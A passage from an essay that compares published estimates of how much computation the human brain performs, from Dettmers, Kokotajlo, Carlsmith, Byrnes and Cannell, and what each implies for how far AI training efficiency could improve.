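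2 × 10¹¹ × 100 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s,

or 50 million times less than Dettmers's figure for the brain.

Dettmers had anticipated the reply that better algorithms could manage with less computation, and called it arrogant. Dettmers argued that brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them heavily, and that nobody who doesn't understand the brain's learning algorithm can promise to beat it. The first point is fair about energy, but an organ that uses energy efficiently can still waste many operations if each one takes little energy in a neuron and a lot in a computer. Dettmers also accepted that AI needn't copy everything in the brain, just as planes don't flap their wings, and asked which details it does need. The estimate modelled each neuron as a convolutional network because that matched the biology best, but matching the biology is the wrong test for what AI needs.

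Kokotajlo's figure comes from a quick reply in the 2021 discussion. Forecasters were then using an estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for human-level AI, partly based on Carlsmith's work, and were discussing whether the new experiment should raise it. Kokotajlo guessed that the network had 100,000 parameters and invited corrections. At one operation per parameter each millisecond, a neuron would take 10⁸ FLOP/s. Kokotajlo gave the total for 10¹¹ neurons as 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but the product is 10¹⁹. The network also had about 10 million parameters, and each takes two operations, which brings the total to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

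Kokotajlo meant 10¹⁷ as a loose upper bound, but it was far too low for that. It happens to be close to the 6 × 10¹⁶ estimate for copying only the cortex with Branch-ELM. Kokotajlo expected people to find a more efficient copy, but thought it would reduce the computation about tenfold, when the actual reduction was in the hundreds. The main argument didn't depend on the number, because the forecasts never assumed that anyone would build AI by simulating neurons.

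In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes lowers Carlsmith's estimate. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better estimate of the number of synapses than 10¹⁵. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second, and Byrnes allows one FLOP for each. The total is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about what one high-end gaming graphics card could do in early 2023. In January 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for AI that met a much lower standard, which Byrnes thought was at least 3,000 times too high.

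Byrnes also applies a hundredfold cut for running the brain's algorithms directly, which he admits he does not justify. This cut works as a safety margin. Someone who rejects it but accepts one FLOP per spike still arrives at 10¹⁴ or less, and so does someone who accepts it but thinks each spike needs 100 FLOP. The 10¹⁴ ceiling is too low only if both assumptions are wrong, or one is badly wrong. If the brain's work required simulating every cortical neuron at Branch-ELM's level of accuracy, the total of 6 × 10¹⁶ would have to be cut by a factor of 600 to fit under the ceiling.

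### How far AI software could still improve

The estimates differ most in what they imply about training. If the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in the 20 years (about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds) a person takes to grow up and learn a profession. A large AI training run takes about 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Estimate for the brain | FLOP/s | FLOP in 20 years | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
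| Byrnes's ceiling | 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 1,600 times as much |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 160 times as much |
| Kokotajlo, as stated | 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 times as much |
| Kokotajlo, with the product corrected | 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10²⁷ | a 60th |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ | a 6,000th |

If Byrnes is right, software that learned as well as a person could train on less than a thousandth of the computation in such a run. This saving would be a minimum, because 10¹⁴ is an upper bound on what the brain's function needs. The comparison favors the brain by leaving out the work that evolution did before birth. However, no training run has yet produced everything that a 20-year-old can do, so treating the two results as equal favors the machine.

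The high estimates don't show that a system needs that much computation to match the brain. Dettmers's figure, if correct, would show only that 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough. It would limit further improvement only if the brain's method were also close to the best possible, and in that case it would be very odd that models trained on a 6,000th of the computation can do so much skilled work.

Even Byrnes's ceiling suggests little reduction in the compute needed to run a trained model. The language model above already runs on 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a fifth of that ceiling, so the estimates don't settle whether the brain's method would use less compute than a single model. The potential reduction would be larger for a system that ran thousands of copies to do one person's work.

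If the brain wastes little computation, a low estimate of how much it performs would limit how far AI training could improve. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the efficiency of the brain, thinks the brain is efficient but grants that emulating it closely could take arbitrarily more computation than the brain itself performs. These views are compatible because an emulation also reproduces detail that contributes nothing to the result. Dettmers also believed the brain is efficient, but applied that belief to an estimate for copying its cells. Applying it to Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ instead would imply that AI training could improve by a factor of about 100, and not much more, by imitating or surpassing the brain.

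Cannell's disagreement with Byrnes is mostly about memory. A 2022 graphics processor could perform about 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, whereas a synapse stores its weight where it is used. According to Byrnes, Cannell expects training a human-level AI to take around 1,000 graphics processors instead of one, because the memory wouldn't fit on one and compressing it would take extra computation. Byrnes replied that GPT-3, a 2020 language model that stores its knowledge compactly, seemed to need about ten times fewer operations per "thought" than the corresponding part of the cortex.

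Byrnes originally argued that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit on a gaming card. Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised some 9,000 books nearly word for word. That exceeds the 16 gigabytes Byrnes had assumed for the PC, and reading through it once would take a tenth of a second even at the card's top speed. Byrnes still kept the forecast, partly because people recall only a small part of what they know at any one moment.
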